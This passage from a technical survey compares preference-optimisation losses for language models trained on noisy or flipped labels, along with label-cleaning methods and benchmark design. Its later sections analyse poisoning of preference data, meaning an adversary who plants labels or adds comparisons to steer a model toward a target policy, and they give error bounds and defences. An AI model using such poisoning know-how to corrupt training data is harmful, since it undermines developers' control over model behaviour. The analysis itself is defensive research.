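$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

IPO stops pushing a pair once it reaches the target, but it does not limit how much harm one wrong label can do, because the gradient weight, $1-2h$, has no upper limit. The weight is 7 for a flipped pair at $h=-3$ and would be 21 at $h=-10$, while DPO's weight cannot exceed 1. Ordinary least-squares regression, which also uses a squared loss, is known to be sensitive to outliers.

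IPO limits how large a margin training on a pair can produce. With $\beta$ at 0.1, memorising a flipped pair can multiply the policy's odds in favour of the wrong answer by at most $e^5$, or about 150. The limit is about a million under conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and plain DPO has none. But a flipped pair's weight still grows as the policy learns the correct preferences, and it roughly doubles in both DPO and IPO. It rises from 0.5 at the start of training to nearly 1 in DPO, and usually from 1 to only about 2 in IPO, because the IPO target keeps most margins between −1/2 and 1/2.

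Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction also works for IPO and for the hinge loss in SLiC. For IPO, subtracting the reversed label's loss moves the target from $\frac12$ to $\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $1-2\varepsilon$. A developer who expects 20% of labels to be flipped at random can therefore keep ordinary IPO and lower $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.06.

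### Losses that discount contradicted pairs

Another approach is to give less weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced, adds a bounded term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(h)+\alpha\,\sigma(-h)\Big]$$

With their usual setting of $\alpha=14$, a pair's weight peaks at 1 when the policy is almost undecided. The weight is 0.39 for the flipped pair at $h=-3$ and 0.17 for the correct pair at $h=3$, so the flipped pair pulls 2.3 times as hard as the correct one, instead of 20 times. With a fifth of labels flipped and all careful annotators in agreement, the margin settles at about 3.8 instead of 1.39.

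The bounded term has the same shape as KTO's loss, and randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't change where its minimum is. But the bounded term alone would train the policy towards certainty in a response that only 51% of people prefer. This is partly why Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss, which trains softer preferences and so might avoid discrimination against minorities.

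Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, compares each pair with the rest of the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(h)^{1/\beta'}\Big]$$

This multiplies a pair's DPO weight by $\sigma(h)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over the data. With the default $\beta'$ of 1, the flipped and correct pairs in the example have equal weights, so training follows the correct labels, which are the majority. With $\beta'$ at 0.5, the correct pair has 20 times the weight of the flipped one. As $\beta'$ grows, the loss approaches plain DPO. The method adds one line of code and needs no estimate of $\varepsilon$, but Wu and colleagues found that noisier data called for a smaller $\beta'$, so the developer still has to tune $\beta'$.

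Dr. DPO reweights the data so that the policy's predictions fit the labels as well as possible, so Wu and colleagues' description of it as optimising for the worst case is misleading. In their example, one pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and another, whose label is flipped, has −1.0. With $\beta'$ at 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0. A true worst-case method would raise the weight of the badly fitted pair, giving the wrong label more influence on training.

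RE-PO is based on an estimate of each label's reliability. The natural way to compute one is Bayes' rule. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$ and the policy's preferences are taken as correct, the probability that a given label is right is

$$q=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-h)}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, $q$ is 17% for the flipped pair and 99% for the correct one. Training can then alternate between computing $q$ for every label and updating the policy with weight $q$ on the label as given and $1-q$ on its reverse. The resulting gradient weights are 0.12 for the flipped pair and 0.04 for the correct one. The average of $1-q$ gives a new estimate of $\varepsilon$, or of each annotator's error rate if the dataset records who labelled each pair.

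These steps minimise $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(h)+\varepsilon\sigma(-h)]$, a loss that Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected as biased. Its average over random flips does differ from the clean loss, but with the right $\varepsilon$ its minimum is still at the true preference, so the bias doesn't change what the policy learns from unlimited data. It also improves on robust DPO in that no single pair's loss can fall below zero or exceed $-\log\varepsilon$.

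Estimating $\varepsilon$ from the same data is less reliable. If 74% of labels favour a response, the true preference could be 74% with no labels flipped, or 90% with 20% of labels flipped. The method can distinguish these cases only through the assumptions built into the policy about how similar pairs relate, and a very flexible network has few such assumptions. Labelling a few hundred pairs a second time gives a better starting value for $\varepsilon$.

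Like KTO, all three methods offer no protection early in training and also discount correct labels that the policy finds hard.

### Soft labels

When several annotators have judged a pair, the share of votes for the winner, $\hat p$, can serve as a soft label between 0.5 and 1. Conservative DPO can use soft labels by replacing $1-\varepsilon$ with $\hat p$ for each pair, which gives a weight of $\hat p-\sigma(h)$. Training then moves $\sigma(h)$ toward the vote share, so for a tied pair it pushes the policy's margin back to zero.

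*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, GDPO, in which a tied pair has no effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,h\big)$$

GDPO gets its name from its derivation, which replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. At the start of training, a pair with a 95% majority has nearly the same weight as in DPO, while one with a 55% majority has a tenth of its DPO weight. If every pair had the same soft label, say 0.8, the loss would be identical to DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by 0.6. GDPO can therefore reduce the effect of noise only when the soft labels show which pairs are more doubtful.

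The paper illustrates the difference with a choice between 100 actions whose rewards increase linearly. The 500,000 training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70. The conservative loss reproduced the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still chose actions near the lower-reward cluster most often. DPO and GDPO moved more probability to high-reward actions. The paper calls the conservative result a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating good text. But the penalty for leaving the reference model causes part of it, and a lower $\beta$ would also shift probability towards the better actions.

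Vote shares need careful handling when there are few votes. A single label gives $\hat p=1$, as if it were certain. If mistakes cause all the disagreement and each annotator errs 20% of the time, a single label and a two-to-one majority are each right 80% of the time. Raw vote shares would still give the single label a factor of 1 and the majority a factor of only 1/3. AI judges can supply soft labels more cheaply, as PaLM 2 did in the paper's experiments, but confident scores from a biased judge give its errors more influence.

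### The losses compared, and their use in reward models

The table shows the weights for the running example, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ where a loss uses it. The last column combines 80% correct and 20% flipped pairs. Training would increase a scaled margin of 3 where the number is positive and shrink it where the number is negative. The scale differs between losses, so weights are best compared within a row.

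| Loss | Flipped pair, $h=-3$ | Correct pair, $h=3$ | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 7 | −5 | −5.4 |
| ROPO, $\alpha=14$ | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Reliability estimate | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| GDPO, every $\hat p=0.8$ | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

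These losses all depend on the pair only through $h$, so they also work for training a reward model if $h$ is replaced by the difference between the two responses' scores. Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models with their loss and then ran PPO as usual. Earlier work had done the same with the conservative loss.

The size of the score gaps matters more in this setting because reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of one response over another by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. If one response is truly preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, the true gap is 2.20. The ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.05, the conservative loss 0.59 and the robust loss 2.20. Halving the gaps has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. Losses that push preferences towards certainty widen the gaps, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ and may encourage over-optimisation.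 A developer who changes the reward model's loss should therefore tune $\beta$ again before comparing results.

### Keep, drop or flip

A developer can also find and deal with wrong labels before training. Most methods need a detector, a model that assesses each pair independently of its label. A reward model or AI judge can score both responses and flag the pair if the rejected one scores higher. Semi-DPO and collaborative reward modelling rely on agreement between models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. PerpCorrect uses another signal, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

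Flagging pairs on which the detector contradicts the label is different from dropping the pairs on which it is least confident. Dropping low-confidence pairs removes near-ties, but random flips affect clear pairs just as often. This explains why Gao and colleagues found that dropping them didn't help against random flips.

ROPO uses the policy it is training to detect wrong labels. After a round of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and trains again. Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss separates flipped pairs from correct ones poorly. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people would choose the same response in each of two pairs, the policy's preferences must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before a flipped pair reliably has a higher DPO loss than a correct one. With ROPO's bounded term, they only have to be within 50 points.

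The comparison makes ROPO look better than it should. Both losses fall steadily as $h$ rises, so for any given policy they would flag exactly the same pairs. The advantage must come from training with the ROPO loss, which leaves flipped pairs with more clearly negative margins. Liang and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B trained on summaries with injected flips. Flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss under ROPO, against about 34% under DPO. Under DPO, flipped and unflipped pairs also became harder to separate as training went on, as expected if the network was memorising flips.

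Those percentages determine whether cleaning is worthwhile. By the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, 10,000 labels with 20% flipped are worth 3,600 clean ones. If 60% of the 2,000 dropped pairs are flipped, the remaining 8,000 have a noise rate of 10% and are worth 5,120. If 34% are flipped, the remaining 8,000 are worth about 3,590, roughly the same as the full set before cleaning.

For a small group of suspect pairs, the same rule gives two thresholds. Dropping the group is better than keeping it if more than $\frac14+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$ of its labels are wrong, and flipping it is better than dropping it if more than $\frac34-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$ are wrong. With 20% noise overall ($\varepsilon=0.2$), a developer should keep groups with less than 35% of labels wrong, drop those between 35% and 65%, and flip the rest. Experts can estimate a group's share of wrong labels by relabelling 100 flagged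 pairs. Soft labels don't need these thresholds, because a pair whose label is as likely to be wrong as right gets no weight.

Dropping a pair also loses its prompt. In an example from Liang and colleagues, one wrong label might cause the filter to discard a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination. To recover such prompts, ROPO generates three new responses to each and pairs them with the two original ones. It labels the original response as better in every pair and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. It doesn't check whether the original response is better. The lowest-loss pair is also the one whose label the policy already fits best, so training on it probably changes the policy little.

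### A benchmark of cleaning methods

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. After cleaning each dataset, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. The baseline was a model trained the same way on the original data. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the responses, and GPT-4o compared the two models on 200 test prompts per dataset.

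The 13 methods combine several detectors with two treatments, removing (R) or flipping (F):

- GPT-4o scores both responses (R, F).
- Eight reward models, trained on the same dataset with different random seeds, rank the pairs by average score gap (R, F).
- Six public reward models vote, and the method flags a pair if all of them contradict the label (R, F) or if more than half do (R, F).
- Perplexity measures how much the prompt helps to predict a response, either for the preferred response alone (R) or for the difference between the two (R, F).
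- A tagging model selects 6,000 prompts that are complex or diverse, without examining the labels (two methods that only remove).

Removing the pairs that a majority of the six reward models rejected gave the highest average reward on all four datasets.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip | Methods that beat no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 of 13 |
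| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 of 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 of 13 |

Across the datasets, removing flagged pairs gave a higher average reward than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both with the same detector. To find out why, they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were generic or invented, and flipping the label doesn't make either one good. Some flagged labels were correct, so flipping them introduced new errors. This fits the thresholds above, because a group that mixes wrong labels, right labels and pairs where neither answer is better should usually be dropped.

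The committee also did better than GPT-4o on pairs where both responses encouraged harmful behaviour. GPT-4o had to favour one response and confirmed the label about half the time. The committee's models tended to split their votes, which made the pair more likely to be removed.

However, cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. The GPT-4o results look more favourable, but they count ties as successes, so a model would score above 50% against an equally good one. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps gave a win-or-tie rate of 68% even though the average reward fell.

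Some of the differences may also be due to chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the average reward to 3.27, while also removing the pairs that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. It seems unlikely that the unanimously rejected pairs were so valuable when the other rejected pairs were so harmful. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

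In other tests, the winning method raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training loss, including all four with robust DPO. Cleaning and a noise-corrected loss can therefore complement each other, but the developer should lower $\varepsilon$ after cleaning, because overestimating it removes the limit on the margin. The method helped all five base models on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it lowered the reward for two of them on UltraFeedback and three on HelpSteer2, whose creators had already filtered the annotations.

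Higher rewards don't prove that a method found the wrong labels. Selecting diverse prompts ignores the labels, yet it did better than leaving the data uncleaned on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li note that, without verified labels, they couldn't measure how many wrong labels each method missed or how many correct ones it removed.

### What cleaning discards

A simple calculation suggests that many correct labels can be lost. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, half easy and half hard, with 10% of the labels flipped in each half, and a detector ranks 95% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones correctly. The detector flags every pair where its ranking differs from the label.

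| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 1,900 |
| Flagged labels that are wrong | 475 (68%) | 325 (17%) |
| Correct labels flagged | 225 | 1,575 |

Removing all the flagged pairs cuts the noise rate from 10% to under 3%, but it also discards 35% of the correct labels on hard pairs. By the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, the value of the dataset rises only from 6,400 clean labels to about 6,600. Removing only the flagged easy pairs leaves more wrong labels but raises the value to about 7,300. A developer should therefore remove a pair only when the detector contradicts the label with high confidence.

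Losing hard pairs does more harm than their number indicates, because after full removal every remaining label agrees with the detector. If the detector overrates long answers, the dataset no longer contains any comparison in which a person preferred the shorter answer and the detector preferred the longer one. A model trained on these labels has no evidence that could correct the detector's bias, and a test set cleaned in the same way would hide the problem.

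Cleaning removes minority views by the same mechanism. Suppose again that 70% of annotators want short answers, 30% want long ones and nobody makes a mistake. A detector that follows the majority will flag every label from the other 30%. Before cleaning, DPO would learn a 70% preference for short answers. After cleaning, the labels are unanimous, so the margin can grow without limit. This does little harm if the goal is a single model for the majority, but it prevents the developer from later offering both styles or learning when each is appropriate.

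Records of who made each label help to distinguish mistakes from minority preferences. Mistakes should be scattered across annotators and directions, while annotators with a minority preference repeatedly contradict the detector in the same way. A reward model used to detect wrong labels in its own training data will rate any flipped label it has memorised as correct. Splitting the data into five parts and checking each with a model trained on the other four avoids this.

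People can also relabel the flagged pairs. In the example, relabelling all 2,600 would cost about a quarter as much as relabelling the whole dataset. The annotators should not see the original labels or know which pairs the detector flagged, and the batch should include some unflagged pairs to show how many wrong labels the detector missed.

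## Errors that follow a pattern or are planted

Most of the corrected losses, and the rule that flipping 20% of labels multiplies the data needed by 2.8, assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But real errors often have a cause, such as labelers' preference for long answers, and someone may plant a few wrong labels to make the model misbehave.

### When more data strengthens the error

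Suppose the worse response is the longer one in a quarter of pairs. Annotators who like long answers mislabel 60% of those pairs and make no mistakes on the rest, so the overall noise rate is 15%. If the same share of errors fell at random, the majority of nine labels on similar pairs would be correct 99% of the time. With the length bias, the majority on the affected pairs is wrong 73% of the time with nine labels and 98% of the time with 101, so collecting more labels strengthens the model's preference for the wrong answer.

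Flipping labels at a rate of ε multiplies a preference's distance from 50/50 by $1-2\varepsilon$. In the affected group ε is 60%, so this factor is −0.2 and the preference reverses. The best policy at a $\beta$ of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the longer, worse response by about 58, as it did for the response with the 60% majority in the earlier comparison of KTO and DPO. If the bias flipped only 40% of the affected labels, training would still favour the better response, but less strongly than it should.

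Correcting for random flips doesn't fix the problem here. With ε set to the true overall error rate of 15%, robust DPO raises the 60% preference for the worse response to 64%. Conservative DPO lowers it to 57%, which still favors the worse response. Losses that discount labels that contradict the policy, such as ROPO and Dr. DPO, can do more harm, because once the policy has learned the bias, the labels they discount are the correct ones.

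This may explain why Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that three kinds of simulated noise did similar harm. At noise rates below 50%, all three simulated annotators were more likely than not to choose the better response in any given pair. The kinds of noise differed in which pairs were likely to be mislabelled, but none consistently favoured a worse kind of answer.

### Flips that depend on length

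Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a length bias in the opposite direction. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues after flipping up to 40% of the labels, either at random or to favor shorter responses. They compared DPO, Dr. DPO and their own method, geometric anchor preference optimization (GAPO). The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

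| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

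When 20% of labels are flipped, DPO loses 0.4 points if the flips are random and 9 points if they depend on length. Dr. DPO beats DPO at every rate of random flips, but once 20% of labels are flipped based on length, it comes last among the methods and ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. This failure is expected when the policy has learned a length bias, because Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that fit what the policy has learned.

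GAPO only ties with DPO when 40% of labels are flipped by length, though Cho and colleagues describe it as the strongest method under such flips. It started higher, so by then it had lost more accuracy than DPO, 14.8 points compared with 11.3. The results include no measure of spread, and DPO did worse with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20%, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

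At each training step, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then measures how far each pair's margin falls. It gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most, and it doesn't estimate a noise rate. With 20% of labels flipped at random, flipped pairs had on average 16.9% less weight than correct ones by the end of the first pass through the data. That reduces their share of the total weight only from 20% to about 17%.

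GAPO also averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, as an earlier method called SimPO does, while DPO adds them up. This may matter more when flips depend on length, but the length test didn't include SimPO, so it can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the new weights. When Cho and colleagues tested both methods on Mistral 7B with 20% random flips, GAPO's length-adjusted win rate fell from 35.7% to 27.8%, and SimPO's from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO kept roughly the lead it had without added flips, but each training step took about twice as long.

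### Flips on the clearest pairs

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) used Llama 3.2 1B to continue short social-media posts. A scoring model rated eight continuations of each opening for fear and anger, and the highest- and lowest-rated ones formed a pair. Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. They put the patterned errors on the pairs with the largest score gaps. Careful annotators would rarely get these pairs wrong, so the pattern resembles sabotage more than carelessness.

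All the methods lost accuracy as the flip rate rose, but their ranking depended on the type of flip. Robust DPO did best under random flips, which it was designed for. When the flipped pairs were those with large gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO beat every other method at higher rates.

TPO is a distributionally robust method, meaning that it trains for the worst case within set limits on how far real use may differ from the data. The full version covers changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. The flip test used only the part for labels, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

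$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}=-\log\sigma(h)+\rho\,\max(h,0)$$

Here $h$ is the scaled margin, as before, and $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels to guard against. The expression is the same as conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=\rho$ for positive margins and plain DPO for negative ones.

The change at zero helps with patterned errors. If a majority $p$ of the labels on similar pairs favours one response, the model learns to prefer that response with probability $p(1-\rho)$, or learns no preference if that value is below 50%. In the length example, a $\rho$ of 0.2 would leave the model indifferent on the affected pairs instead of favouring the worse response. The same $\rho$ would also keep the model from learning a genuine preference that 60% of people share.

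Jian and Yang left conservative DPO out of the flip test, so it isn't clear how much TPO improves on that older loss. They also chose every method's settings using clean validation labels, which a developer whose data contains planted errors may not have. They set robust DPO's assumed flip rate to at most 20%, half the highest rate in the test.

TPO's protection against flipped labels helped little when the labeling standard changed between training and testing. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained on labels that mostly rewarded fear and tested on labels that mostly rewarded anger. DPO scored 82.9%, TPO with only its label protection scored 83.3%, and the full method scored 85.4%, so most of the gain over DPO depended on TPO's other parts.

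### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

If errors have a pattern, a model may be able to learn it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) in *When Human Preferences Flip*. It uses the loss that the reliability estimates described earlier are based on, but estimates a separate noise rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair instead of using a single rate. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. A pair with an $\varepsilon_i$ of 50% has no influence, and above 50% the method treats the label as reversed.

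To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues simulated label flips with a model built from the same kinds of features. The model flipped every pair whose predicted flip probability exceeded 80%, and they adjusted it to flip the desired share of the data. They gave FA-DPO only the length features so that its own model wouldn't match the simulation exactly. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs for Pythia 1B trained on UltraFeedback.

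| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

Robust DPO is the best of the older methods at flip rates from 10% to 30% and the worst at 40%, where it does worse than both plain DPO and random guessing. On a second dataset, a version of Anthropic's dialogues with a much larger gap between the paired responses, it also goes from best to worst of the older methods. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the flip rate as well as the pattern of errors.

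FA-DPO hardly gets worse as the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 40%. The simulated flips follow a fixed logistic rule based on measurable features, and a model of the same form can learn the rule and correct for the flips. With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9%, while DPO reached 65.0%. A developer who guesses the form of the error correctly could gain this much, but real annotators may not follow a logistic rule.

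Accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the generated text. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate for Pythia 1B was 67.0% without added flips, 56.4% with 20% of labels flipped, and 64.4% with 40% flipped, even though accuracy at 40% had fallen almost to chance.

FA-DPO's flip model can't represent the length bias in the opening example. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in length, which stay the same if the responses are swapped. The model can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they favour the longer one. A feature recording whether the labelled winner is longer would let it learn this, but the method would then need other evidence, such as expert labels, to tell a bias from a real preference for detail.

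The ranking of methods changes when errors follow a pattern, but these papers don't establish a new ranking. Each paper used a different pattern, and in each the newly proposed method performed best at most of the patterned flip rates. A developer can get a better comparison by relabelling a sample, finding which pairs tend to be mislabelled, and testing candidate methods on simulated flips with the same pattern.

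### Planted labels and privacy noise

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) models planted errors with an adversary who can inspect the whole dataset before setting the labels on up to a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons. The paper combines this corruption with noise that protects annotators' privacy. A system can flip each label at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$ before storing it, so nobody who sees the stored label can be sure what the annotator chose.

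One analysis covers both reward modelling and DPO, because both are logistic regression in the linear setting described earlier. Leaving out smaller terms, Zhou and colleagues proved that the error in the learned weights is at most

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)\quad\text{if the corruption comes before the privacy noise,}$$

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{1-2\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)\quad\text{if it comes afterwards.}$$

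As in the guarantee for robust DPO, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible margins. More comparisons shrink the $n$ term but not the $\alpha$ term. If 1% of labels are planted and there is no privacy noise, the two terms are equal at 100 comparisons per feature. With more comparisons than that, planted labels account for most of the error bound, and halving their term requires removing three quarters of them. When the data vary enough in every feature, a different bound grows with $\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt\alpha$, but its $\alpha$ term doesn't shrink with more data either.

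The order matters because the learner has to undo the privacy noise. For example, if a label is 1 when the first response won and 0 when it lost, and the system flips 25% of labels, the learner replaces each stored 1 with 1.5 and each stored 0 with −0.5 to get the right averages. Changing a stored label after the privacy step therefore moves the learner's input by 2. A label changed before that step goes through the random flips, so the change moves the input by only 1 on average. By the first pair of bounds, a developer could tolerate only a quarter as many planted labels after the privacy step as before it for the same lasting error.

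A developer who adds privacy noise should therefore take extra care to protect the stored labels. The same applies to noise-corrected losses, since the DPO version of this learner is equivalent to robust DPO. Raising the assumed flip rate also increases the influence of each planted label.

These bounds are upper limits, so actual errors may be smaller. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the extra factor for late corruption is unavoidable when the data vary in every feature, and that in other cases a better analysis could reduce it to its square root. In their experiments on GPT-2 Large, late corruption did more harm. With random flips alone, they proved that the reward lost by the final DPO policy falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Chowdhury and colleagues had proved only a rate of $1/n^{1/4}$, at which halving the bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

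The main difference between the guarantees for RLHF and DPO is that RLHF needs comparisons that cover the behaviour of one good policy, while DPO needs them to cover every policy the model could represent, which is usually a much stronger requirement. However, the RLHF guarantee depends on choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. The two-stage pipeline described earlier doesn't do this, so the advantage doesn't automatically apply to it.

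### Which pipeline is easier to steer

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to push a model towards a target policy. They concluded that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. DPO should therefore have an advantage against attempts to plant drastic changes in behaviour, but not small ones.

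The analysis assumes linear rewards, log-linear policies and an attacker who knows the training setup and can produce responses with any required features. The attacker adds comparisons instead of flipping existing labels. The analysis gives a lower bound on the ratio between the two pipelines' requirements, but this bound can be below one, so it doesn't prove that DPO is safer in absolute terms. The bound is also uninformative if the target is close to the reference model or the clean dataset is large.

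The extra resistance also depends on a penalty that Nika and colleagues add to the ordinary DPO loss, based on the squared distance between the policy's weights and the reference model's. Their guarantee for DPO weakens as that penalty shrinks and disappears without it, so a developer who uses the standard loss can't rely on it. Neither this guarantee nor the coverage argument for RLHF is a good reason to choose one pipeline over the other. Recording where each label came from and keeping a test set labelled by trusted people are useful precautions with either pipeline.

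## Designing a fair comparison

Theory can't predict which method will lose the least performance on a particular dataset, so a developer has to test the candidates or judge how well someone else tested them. The steps below are in order because judging the results carefully at the end can't correct an early mistake, such as giving one method extra data.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the unit of budget and count all the data behind each method | A method looks efficient because somebody else paid for its labels |
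| 2. Use the same starting model, prompts and responses | Better responses pass for a better loss |
| 3. Measure the noise already in the labels | "20% noise" really means 35% |
| 4. Cross dataset size with noise rate | The test misses the point where one method overtakes another |
| 5. Tune every method equally at each noise rate | The best-tuned method wins |
| 6. Choose a judge that didn't label the training data | Copying the labeller's quirks counts as quality |
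| 7. Control for length and for distance from the reference model | Longer answers or a weaker penalty pass for robustness |
| 8. Repeat with new seeds and compare on the same prompts | Luck decides the ranking |
| 9. Report quality, degradation and data needed | A method that learned little looks robust |

### The budget and the starting point

The budget can be measured in labels, money or annotator time. Splitting 10,000 comparisons into 20,000 ratings of single responses gives KTO twice as many labels as DPO, although annotators read 20,000 responses either way. Money or time is therefore the better unit when methods use different kinds of feedback. If every method trains on comparisons, counting comparisons is enough.

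Comparisons that use an existing reward model often don't count the data it was trained on, which can be a large part of the total. For example, if on-policy DPO gets its labels from a public reward model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons, while ordinary DPO gets 10,000 human labels, the result is weak evidence about which method needs less data. *Tulu 3* avoids this problem in its comparison of PPO and DPO by training the reward model on a preference mix developed for DPO and using the same prompts for both methods. A fair comparison should also count labels used for tuning.

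The training stages before the comparison matter as much as the data. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions with an AI judge, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% with the original ORPO and 23.4% with SFT followed by DPO. Applying ORPO's preference loss after the same separate SFT stage raised its win rate to 24.1%, too close to DPO's to distinguish from a tie.

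Methods that generate new responses during training need a separate category. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs and placed DPO among the best. Its version of DPO collected new preferences throughout training, so the result doesn't apply to DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

### Noise rates and dataset sizes

Adding 20% random flips to data with 25% of labels already wrong gives a noise rate of 35%, by the earlier formula. The same formula gives the other columns below, and the last row applies the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule.

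| Random flips added | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual noise rate | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Clean labels that 10,000 are worth | 2,500 | 1,600 | 900 | 400 | 100 |

A chart showing 0% to 40% of labels flipped would therefore cover only actual noise rates from 25% to 45%, and the labels at its "clean" end would already have lost three quarters of their value. To reach a chosen noise rate $\varepsilon$ from a starting rate $\varepsilon_0$, a developer needs to flip a share $(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)/(1-2\varepsilon_0)$ of the labels. Rates below $\varepsilon_0$ require expert relabelling or a simulated annotator.

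This arithmetic assumes that the existing errors are random. If annotators mislabel 60% of the pairs in some group, flipping a random 20% of labels lowers that group's noise rate to 56%. The added noise slightly weakens the bias, so a method may look more tolerant of flips than it is.

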